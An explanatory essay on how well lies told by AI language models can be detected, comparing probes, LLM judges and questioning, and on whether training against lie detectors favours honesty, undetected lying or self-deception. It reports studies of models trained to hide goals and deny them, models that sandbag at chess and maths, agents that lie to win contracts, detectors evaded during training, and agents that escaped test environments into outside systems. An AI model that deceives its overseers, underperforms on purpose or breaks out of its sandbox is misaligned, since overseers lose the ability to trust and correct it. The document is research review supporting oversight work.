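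Dan has much of the protection that Ben gets from self-deception. He is not hiding a truth that could make him nervous, and there is no mechanic's report for a buyer to find. But he has not convinced himself that the car is sound, so he may still have it checked before a long journey of his own. If the aim is to avoid the signs of conscious lying, indifference seems to achieve it with less risk to the seller.

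Like self-deception, indifference has this advantage over conscious lying only if listeners can read those signs. Otherwise, Alice does better, because she knows about the fault and can plan around it. But indifference also saves the effort of finding out what is true, so it can be worthwhile even when listeners notice nothing.

Defenders of Trivers can reply that people cannot be indifferent to what they already know. Someone who has had an affair has a view on whether it happened, and a hunter sees his own arrows miss. In such cases, a person who wants to mislead others has to lie consciously or change what he remembers and believes. Many of Trivers's examples are like this, because people usually have plenty of evidence about their own conduct and abilities and care a good deal about what it shows.

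The experiments also suggest that people who want to persuade others do not stay indifferent. The people writing about Mark and the contestants in the intelligence test both moved towards the views they had to promote, and employers found claims more credible when the contestants believed them. Someone like Dan, who speaks without believing what he says, might therefore be less convincing than Ben. Neither experiment compared speakers like Dan with people who had deceived themselves, so a practised bluffer might still do just as well.

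## How well lies by AI systems can be detected

People who oversee an AI system have several advantages over the judges in the research on human lies, who usually heard a speaker once and could not see what the speaker knew. Most such systems run on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The company running the model can keep a full record of what it read and wrote, often including the reasoning it wrote out before answering. The company can also ask the same question hundreds of times, with and without giving the model a reason to lie, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts. Finally, the company can record the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

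Outsiders usually have much less access, because companies want to protect trade secrets and private data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices, and they could not query the main model involved.

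Researchers in this field usually count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model is trying to mislead anyone. "Believes" here usually means that the model consistently gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to lie.

### Judges, questions and probes

An overseer can have a second model read the transcript and judge whether the first model lied. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. It read each conversation, including the suspect model's written reasoning, and rated from 0 to 10 its confidence that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a verdict of lying.

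Besides using cues, such a judge can sometimes recognise that a claim is false or contradicts something earlier in the record. But if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, the transcript may contain no evidence either way. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that develops probes, illustrates two further weaknesses of such judges. It trained a model that judged dangerous answers accurately, except that it always approved its own answers about bioweapons. It also trained a model to cheat on a programming problem and add a dubious justification, which led a weaker judge to accept the program.

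The overseer can also question the suspect model. The simplest question is "Did you lie?", but a model that has lied once may lie again. The overseer can instead ask 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, then use a classifier to find patterns in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no. This works only if having just lied changes how the model answers other questions.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. An overseer can apply it to the original statement or to the answer to a follow-up question, and can write that answer for the model. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

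### How a probe works

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a well-known probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Training and using it takes five steps:

1. Researchers give the model unfinished statements of fact, with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive.
2. They record the activations for the last five tokens of each unfinished statement, at one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation).
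3. They fit a classifier that gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high when the instruction was to deceive and low when it was to be honest.
4. They run the probe on the model's answers to ordinary requests, average the score over each answer, and choose a cut-off that only 1% of these answers exceed.
5. They score a new statement in the same way and call it a lie if its average exceeds the cut-off.

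For a single token, the calculation in step 3 is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where each h is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant.

The true positive rate is the share of lies flagged as lies, and the false positive rate is the share of honest statements flagged as lies. For the human judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, these rates were 47% and 39%. The original report on the probe gave a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had calculated the cut-off from individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the true positive rate on one set of role-played lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

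Even the corrected rates are far better than people achieve, but when lies are rare, false alarms still outnumber detected lies, as they do for human listeners. If ten of a model's 10,000 statements are lies, a probe with these rates would flag about seven of the lies and 100 honest statements, so only about one in 15 flagged statements would be a lie. An overseer checking millions of statements therefore needs a very low false positive rate.

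Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. It does not depend on a cut-off score. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Humans judging strangers would score about 0.56.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first asked each model a question neutrally, then asked it again in one of 12 settings designed to produce lies. Some models played chess badly after reading that they would be shut down for playing too well. Others denied facts while acting as press officers, agreed with a user's mistaken opinion or gave a false account of their own reasoning.

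The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in this training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking a model without this training. What the detectors learned seemed to depend on how the lies looked. For example, training on one false claim of inability helped them detect the deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

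A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning when the researchers asked it whether there had been a lie. Models generally did better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because in some settings the instructions told the model to lie, and a judge that sees those instructions can easily spot the lie.

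Probes show a similar drop. Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on lies that four models told under instruction. Access to activations helped with lies of this kind, as 100 example transcripts with one layer of activations gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without activations. With all the data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. Training on more examples often slightly lowered scores on new kinds, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise an instruction to lie.

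The new kinds of lies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of models' lies and honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one kind in which the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as whether it is human. In another, the model gives a wrong answer to a user who appears to want help with a weapon.

Cooney and colleagues compared models that lied because of instructions or pressure in a prompt with models trained to lie. Across 31 models, all four of their detectors worked better on prompted lies by more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One kind made up citations when asked about AI safety.

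The first two rows of the table show AUROC. The others show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies judged correctly and the share of honest statements judged correctly. People judging strangers have a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

| Study | Detector | Familiar lies | Unfamiliar lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned model | 0.95 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Probe | 0.99 | 0.67 |
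| Cooney and colleagues | Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues use "familiar" for prompted lies and "unfamiliar" for lies by the models trained to lie. The judge, a second model that read the transcripts, did best on these trained liars, scoring 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that the suspect model's written reasoning revealed, and the judge could read that reasoning.

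Despite the 0.52, the first probe could still partly separate the trained liars' lies from their honest answers. Its AUROC on these models was 0.75, so the lies tended to score higher. The cut-off had been chosen on ordinary answers and was in the wrong place for these models.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tests lie detectors on models that falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The researchers built one detector by comparing a model's activations when it played people who falsely denied knowledge with its activations when it played honest people. This detector flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly reacting to the words of a denial.

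To remove this clue, the researchers compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, and wrote the same denial after each. The resulting detector partly separated lies from identically worded honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.79 on one model and 0.84 on another. It barely worked on a third model and failed on a fourth, though the test on the fourth had only 34 lies.

The results look weaker still when few false positives are allowed. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of the six detectors Al Zami and colleagues tested caught 47% of the lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents, which act through software tools, and reported an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. But the probe caught only 56.8% of the cases when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

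### Broader training

One response to these failures is to use a different probe for each kind of deception instead of a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best probe for each kind improved AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The researchers chose these probes after seeing the results. Tests on artificial data suggest that the approach can also work when an overseer knows the kind of deception in advance, but this requirement is a serious limitation because an overseer may not know how a model will lie.

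Another response is to train probes on many kinds of lie at once. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of lie worked on only some of the others, but a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This suggests that models represent falsehood in a partly general way, though the researchers tested that probe only on kinds of lie it had been trained on.

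*Telling FIBS* tried this on a much larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. To avoid guessing at beliefs, the researchers mostly used statements that contradicted something earlier in the same transcript. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret second one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best judge that read only the agents' actions. At a false positive rate of 1%, a probe on one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a judge did.

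The researchers also tested probes on eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. AUROC was above 0.90 for five models and reached 0.997 for one. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe could tell the denials apart almost perfectly, which no judge could do from the denials alone. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect more than the wording of a lie.

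The researchers also asked the eight models whether they had told the truth and measured how strongly each leaned towards admitting a lie. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The study therefore does not show that probes are always needed, although these models may have been unusually easy to expose by questioning.

### Finding real lies to test on

Unlike researchers who run experiments on human lies, those studying AI have to work out what a model believes before they can say whether it lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector properly. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what an opponent will think, but an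 opossum plays dead by reflex, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever it sees a certain phrase may be more like the opossum.

Role-play makes it harder to label which replies are lies. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write prompts like those in the test, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who says something false on stage is not lying, so a detector that did not flag this reply might be correct.

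A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalise a detector for correctly judging the statement to be sincere.

Labelling errors are common enough to affect the scores. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a second check. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the part of Liars' Bench in which a model gives a wrong answer to a dangerous user. It disputed 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. Goyal and colleagues' probe scored only 0.49 on this kind of lie for the same model. Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.77, so labelling errors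 alone do not explain the probe's low score.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training models whose written reasoning shows the belief. One model, for example, reasons that it knows the user is female and then denies knowing the user's gender. To check that this was more than a learned phrase, the researchers asked it to translate sentences into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The better version of these models acted on the intended belief in 78% of such tests. But researchers can prove that a model believes something it denies only if they can already detect the lie another way. Their tests therefore leave out lies that no available method can reveal, which overseers would most need a detector to catch.

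Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones. They do not claim that the detectors will fail. An AUROC of 0.99 on lies told under instruction is good evidence that a detector catches lies of that kind. It is weak evidence that the detector would catch a system that deceives its developers for reasons of its own, especially when scores fall so far between one artificial kind of lie and another. Poor results are also open to doubt, since a detector may have been marked wrong for missing a "lie" that the model believed.

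There may also be no single thing inside a model that a detector could identify as deception. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) compare looking for one to seeing Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asking where the university is. Deception might similarly consist in the way many processes work together. Probes can detect some lies, which suggests that part of deception is easier to find, but this does not show that every kind of deception leaves the same trace.

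### Reading beliefs and checking outcomes

A detector that works as intended detects whether the model represents its own claim as false, so it should not flag a false claim that the model represents as true. Similarly, a buyer who could read minds would catch Alice but not Carla or Ben.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found what looks like such a case. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free tier. When business customers asked about the hidden goal, the probe detected 94% of the false denials, with a false positive rate of 2%. When free customers asked, the probe detected only 2%, no more than its false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, one that in a sense believes it has no hidden goal. They concede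 that their probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief".

Another of their models deliberately did badly at mathematics and denied it. The probe was poor at detecting these denials, with an AUROC of 0.63, but reached 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Without that example, the model may not have represented its denial as false.

Models may also be sincerely wrong about their own reasoning. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a star next to an answer led models to choose it even when it was wrong, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. The researchers labelled these explanations lies, but acknowledged that the part of the process that produces them may have no access to the real cause. If so, the model is making up a plausible reason without hiding anything, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

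Some detectors do not measure what the speaker believes. The probe in *AgentDecept* used the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what a different model, Gemini, had done, so it was not detecting Gemini's internal knowledge that a statement was false. The output of such a detector is closer to a second model's assessment of the record, and it might flag a sincere error if the record contradicted the statement.

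Overseers can check an AI system's actions and their results instead of relying on what it says. They can run its code, look up its citations and compare its report with the log of its actions. Cooney and colleagues note that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so overseers need to look for harmful behaviour directly. Smith and colleagues add that actions can be better evidence of belief than words, because a system may act in ways that contradict what it says.

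Checks on outcomes have their own drawbacks. Some claims, such as a model's promise about how it will behave after release, have no outcome to check yet. A single harmful action may also look like a mistake, whereas evidence that the model acted knowingly would suggest that it might try again. But these checks do not depend on what the model believes. An overseer who compared the model's advice to business customers with its advice to free customers would find the bias towards Bird Labs, even if the model sincerely denied it.

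## What training an AI with a lie detector favours

A lie detector applied to a finished model can warn overseers but doesn't change the model. Developers can also use one during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This resembles natural selection because whatever scores well becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended it. If flagged answers get a lower reward, training will favour answers that the detector doesn't flag, which may still be dishonest.

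### Honesty, undetected lying and sincere error

Suppose a developer asks a coding system whether its program passed every test, and one test has failed. An honest system reports the failure. A lying system registers the failure but says every test passed, and the detector misses the lie. A self-deceived system says the same and believes it, because training has taught it to skip the results or to blame failures on the tests. The honest system is like a seller who admits the gearbox is failing. The lying system is like Alice, and the self-deceived one is like Ben, who avoided the mechanic.

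A lie involves a mismatch between what the system says and what it believes. Training can remove the mismatch by changing the statement, which makes the system honest, or by changing the belief, which makes it sincerely wrong. A detector that responds only to the mismatch would give both outcomes equally good scores.

In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI researcher Christiano (2016) suggested that many human biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. If the same applies to AI training, a better lie detector could make self-deception more likely, because it makes lying harder while the system still earns reward for looking good.

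### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) used Trivers's theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* to argue that requiring AI systems to be honest would not make them safe. He expects companies and governments to compete by adopting the most effective systems, so the traits that help a system spread will become common. Rewarding good behaviour in tests is not enough to prevent deception, because a system can behave well during tests and badly at other times. Volkswagen, for instance, fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests.

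Hendrycks then considers a stronger safeguard, in which developers can reliably read a system's beliefs and ensure that it says only what it believes. If they asked about its plans, they would know the answer was sincere, but the system might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe for people. It would have no reason to report the plan, and its overseers would be unlikely to stop it. Hendrycks concludes that competition could favour systems that appear more benevolent than they are and believe in their own benevolence.

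His account of human lying relies on weak evidence. He lists a higher voice and fidgeting among the signs of a liar, but these barely distinguish lies from truths. This matters less for his argument about AI, which assumes a working detector. Trivers's critics say people have little reason to deceive themselves when others rarely notice their lies. But a system whose overseers could read its beliefs would be caught whenever it lied, so the gap in detection between lying and self-deception would be as wide as possible.

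A wide gap only shows that self-deception does better than lying. Training would favour self-deception only if a self-deceived system also got more reward than an honest one, and there are three reasons to doubt that it would.

Developers choose what to reward, so they can reward honesty directly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at OpenAI. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" about how it behaved, and the reward for the confession depends only on how honest it is. The model keeps the reward for the main answer even if it confesses that it misbehaved to earn it. Admitting the truth therefore doesn't reduce its reward, and the model gains nothing by hiding the truth from its developers or from itself.

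This answers Hendrycks well if the scorer can tell what the model did. If the scorer can check only whether the model believes its confession, a model that wrongly thinks it behaved well will earn full marks. Barak and colleagues also present it as a hypothesis that this training will make confessions as honest as possible.

False beliefs can also make a system worse at its work. A coding system that believes a broken program works will not repair it, and will lose reward when the program fails. But this applies mainly to beliefs about the task. A system that steers customers towards one company may do so equally well whether or not it believes it is impartial. In the payoff model, the loss from the false belief, k, could then be close to zero. Overseers most need accurate answers about a system's own aims, and false beliefs about those aims may reduce its reward least.

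The remaining reason is that overseers can check what a system does as well as what it believes. Hendrycks himself proposes an "artificial conscience", a separate module that examines the actions a system is considering and blocks unacceptable ones, along with tools for inspecting the system's inner workings. He considers these internal safeguards necessary but not sufficient, and also wants institutions to regulate AI systems from outside. Checks on actions work even when the system is sincere, but they fail when the inspector makes the same mistake as the system.

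An AI can already do harm by acting on a false belief it sincerely holds. In September 2026 Anthropic described incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but did not attempt concealment. A lie detector would probably have flagged little. But the models got their false belief from their instructions, so these incidents are not evidence that training produces self-deception.

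### A lie detector in the training process

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests whether training with a lie detector produces honest models or models that lie undetected. In the paper's scenario, a developer has two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer an appealing lie to the truth unless they know it is a lie, while expensive reviewers always recognise lies and reject them. To save money, the developer has the expensive reviewers check a small sample of answers, trains a detector on that sample, and then sends the expensive reviewers only the answers the detector flags.

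Cundy and Gleave created about 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer is that there have been none. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

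Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the detector and simulated the reviewers' choices on the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated reviewers usually preferred the answer with the higher value. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the research, they chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and the truth over a detected lie 88%.

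With these rewards, it is easy to calculate when lying should stop paying. If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

Telling the truth always earns 1, so it earns more on average than lying whenever p is above one third. This is the same threshold as in the car example. Compared with telling the truth, an undetected lie gains 1 and a detected lie loses 2.

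When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, one training method, GRPO, produced models that gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The other method, DPO, involves less trial and error. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 questions.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector before training | Average reward for lying at that rate | Reward for the truth | Deceptive answers after training |
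|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 1 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 1 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 1 | 15% |

The model in the first row should have earned more than three times as much by telling the truth, yet it almost always lied. The calculation fails because it treats the detection rate as fixed. Cundy and Gleave measured that rate on the lies in their dataset, before the model had adapted. Training then strengthened the answers that earned the most, which were undetected lies. As the model changes, the detector may catch a much smaller share of its lies. If that share fell to 10%, for example, a lie would earn 1.7 on average, well above the reward for the truth. The trained models that lied almost always escaped the detector used in their training. As in the arms race between human liars and listeners, detection has to keep working after liars adapt to it.

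### What made the models honest

Cundy and Gleave found three conditions that favoured honesty: an accurate detector, a strong pull towards an honest starting model, and less exploration during training.

When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied less than 25% of the time. Such a detector leaves few undetected lies in the training data, so the model has little opportunity to learn that they are rewarded. Cundy and Gleave recommend using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

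Raising the detection rate also produces more false alarms. To catch over 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, expensive reviewers corrected these mistakes. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version that penalized every flagged answer without review. In early results, lying became more common again when the detector caught between 90% and 100% of lies and false alarms were frequent. Punishing people who tell the truth weakens their reason to be honest, and the same may be true of models.

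The pull towards the starting model comes from a penalty that developers commonly include in training. They subtract an amount from the reward that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model it started from:

total = reward − β × distance from the starting model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, increasing β from 0 to 0.5 reduced deceptive answers from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, increasing β made much less difference. The penalty helps only if the starting model is reasonably honest. Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest, although it still gave deceptive answers to about 22% of the questions before Cundy and Gleave trained it.

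Exploration means trying different answers and learning from the results. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and receives a reward for each. In DPO, it learns from a fixed pair of answers written by someone else, so it gets less information about which lies succeed. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average, and less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. However, DPO usually produces less capable models, so developers have a reason to choose GRPO even though it is riskier.

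These results may not hold for the most capable models. Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Their detectors were slightly more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn that some lies succeed. The experiment used only one dataset, and the detector had learned from the same kind of lies it had to judge. Since detectors do much worse on unfamiliar lies, developers may find it hard to reach 90% outside such an experiment.

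The experiment also provides almost no evidence about self-deception. The detector read the activations of the original Llama model as it processed each answer, not those of the model in training, so the model in training would have gained nothing by changing its beliefs. That model was also given the relevant facts when it answered, so it is unlikely to have sincerely believed the opposite. Cundy and Gleave compared honesty with undetected lying. Testing Hendrycks's argument would require a detector that reads the beliefs of the model in training.

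### Agents that revise their own strategy

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim to have seen self-deception emerge among AI agents competing for work. In each of their 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract. Each agent has a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines, but the client sees only what the agents say. For example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in ten days but charges at least $6,500. Either can win by lying about its weakness. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the agents' statements against their profiles.

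After a bidding session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once. The underlying model didn't change. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the revision and 48% after it, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 64% to 78%.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common, but a single revision is not enough to show this. The client also had no way to check any claim, so an agent lost nothing by lying unless the lie sounded implausible. The result supports Trivers's first premise, that deceiving others often benefits the deceiver, but Ying and colleagues did not test whether agents adapt to avoid detection.

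The comparison with honesty is also weaker than it sounds. Some agents were advised to win without lying, and they often succeeded. But two of them, Gemini and Kimi, still made deceptive claims in about 40% of their turns. They made more than five such claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents given no advice. Ying and colleagues take the higher number as a sign that honest agents have to argue harder, but they define it as a count of distinct deceptive claims. These agents were not honest, so their results are not evidence of how well honesty works.

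To study self-deception, Ying and colleagues asked agents from three models whether their own statements had been deceptive. Agents that had revised their strategy freely, or with advice to be honest, recognised every deceptive statement the auditor had found. Agents that had been encouraged to deceive recognised fewer, 67% for Gemini and 70% for Qwen. Ying and colleagues attribute the missed statements to agents redefining their lies as legitimate, which they say can develop into self-deception.

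The evidence doesn't support calling this self-deception. An agent told to win at all costs may deny a lie while knowing that it lied, or it may disagree with the auditor about what counts as deceptive. Nobody measured what the agents believed. Agents that weren't encouraged to deceive faced the same competition and recognised all their lies, so competition alone does not seem to have produced self-deception.

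"Rationalisation" better describes what some agents did, because they made excuses for conduct they had recognised as deceptive. One admitted that a false statement was deceptive but called it "a necessary strategic move". Others said they were following instructions, or that bluffing was normal in negotiations. People who do this may be fooling themselves about whether their conduct was acceptable, but they still remember what they did.

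### When deceiving evaluators adds to fitness

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors. Each program can produce several new designs, which can produce further designs, so the possible programs form a branching tree. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants.

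Fitness does not have to increase in this model, since a program may design worse successors. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy that only ever produces further copies of itself. These copies preserve any success a program has achieved. Under these assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach.

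Harris then supposes that human evaluators reward a program both for its real capability and for its skill in deceiving them:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If capability can contribute at most 10 to fitness and deception at most 2, average fitness can approach its limit of 12 only if capability approaches 10 and deception approaches 2. Selection therefore pushes both towards their maximum. High capability does not protect the evaluators, because a program that deceives them will receive more computing power than an equally capable one that does not.

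The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that deception adds to fitness. If a reliable detector made every deceptive program less fit than an honest one, the same mathematics would favour honesty. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still score well without being useful, but selection would no longer specifically favour those that deceive people.

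The model does not distinguish lying from self-deception, but it can be extended to cover both. If a detector removes the reward for conscious lies but not for sincere false claims, sincere deceivers would be the fittest, as Hendrycks fears, provided that the programs can produce them. This follows partly because Harris assumes that deception and capability are independent, so a false belief never makes a program less capable. Whether that assumption is realistic depends on what the belief is about. Harris also calls the model extremely simplified, since its programs cannot communicate or respond to what people do.

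### How far training resembles evolution

The comparison between natural selection and training works best when the test for deception is imperfect. Both processes can favour deception without anyone planning it. If some deceivers pass the test, whatever helped them pass becomes more common. Cundy and Gleave's results show this happening with lies, and Trivers supposed that it had happened with self-deception.

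Unlike natural selection, AI training has developers who choose what it rewards and can change that when they see bad results. They can also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and keep some detectors out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the others, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Our ancestors had no comparable group of listeners to whom liars had never had the chance to adapt.

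These advantages apply mainly inside a company. Hendrycks's argument also covers competition between finished systems, where no single developer sets the reward. If customers prefer a system that gives a flattering account of itself, its maker may gain market share and other companies may copy it. Such competition is closer to natural selection, although governments and customers can still demand checks on what systems do.

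Another difference makes self-deception more likely in AI systems than in people. A person who holds a false belief carries it into every situation, as Ben does when he drives his faulty car. Training penalises a false belief only if it lowers the reward for something the model does in training. A model could therefore hold a false belief about its own motives without ever being penalised for it.

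AI systems can also change much faster than humans evolve. Genetic mutations are random and mostly small, whereas training adjusts a model in the direction that raises its reward, and a system that designs its successors could make large changes in a single step. Even if people did evolve self-deception, the time it took is a poor guide to how soon it could appear in AI systems.

### Whether training has produced sincere error

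No experiment described here has shown that training against a lie detector makes a system believe something false about itself. The closest case is Hollinsworth and colleagues' Bird Labs model, which may have believed its denials to free customers. But they trained it to have a hidden goal and deny having it, not to evade a detector. Its denials to free customers were also partly true, since it behaved normally with them.

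Other studies have found changes that only resemble self-deception. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reported that motivated reasoning increased steadily during reinforcement learning, but a biased written argument does not show that a model believes its conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared assistants' claims with estimates of their beliefs, before and after training on human feedback, and concluded that this training can make assistants more prone to bullshit. Such an assistant is more like Dan, the seller who never wondered about his gearbox, than like Ben.

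A model's answers alone may not reveal which of these has happened. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) points out that a model can explain its own reasoning wrongly because of how it was trained or because it is deliberately concealing something. Reading the model's activations can help, but the results are easy to misinterpret.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates one such mistake. In a simple game, models had to tell an ally the value of a secret number, either 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. After training, one model misled the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies then got the secret number almost exactly backwards in conversations with rivals (AUROC 0.006, where 0.5 is chance). This could suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth or had come to believe its own lie.

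A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned to recognise the correct answer in the game instead of the true number. With allies, the two are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals, they are opposites, so a probe that recognises the answer will get the truth backwards. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it identified the true number perfectly (an AUROC of 1), so rewarding the model for lying had not erased the truth. However, the instructions stated the secret number, so the probe may just have read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu claims only that the truth was still readable in the activations, not that the model believed or used it.

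A convincing test of Hendrycks's argument would compare two copies of the same model, both trained on a task that rewards a false claim, such as saying that a broken program works. Training would also penalise one copy whenever a detector reading its activations judged its claim to be a lie. Researchers would then observe how each copy acted when nobody was asking about the claim. A system that says its program works but avoids relying on it is probably lying. If only the copy trained with the detector built on the broken program, that would be good evidence that training with the detector had made it believe its own claim.
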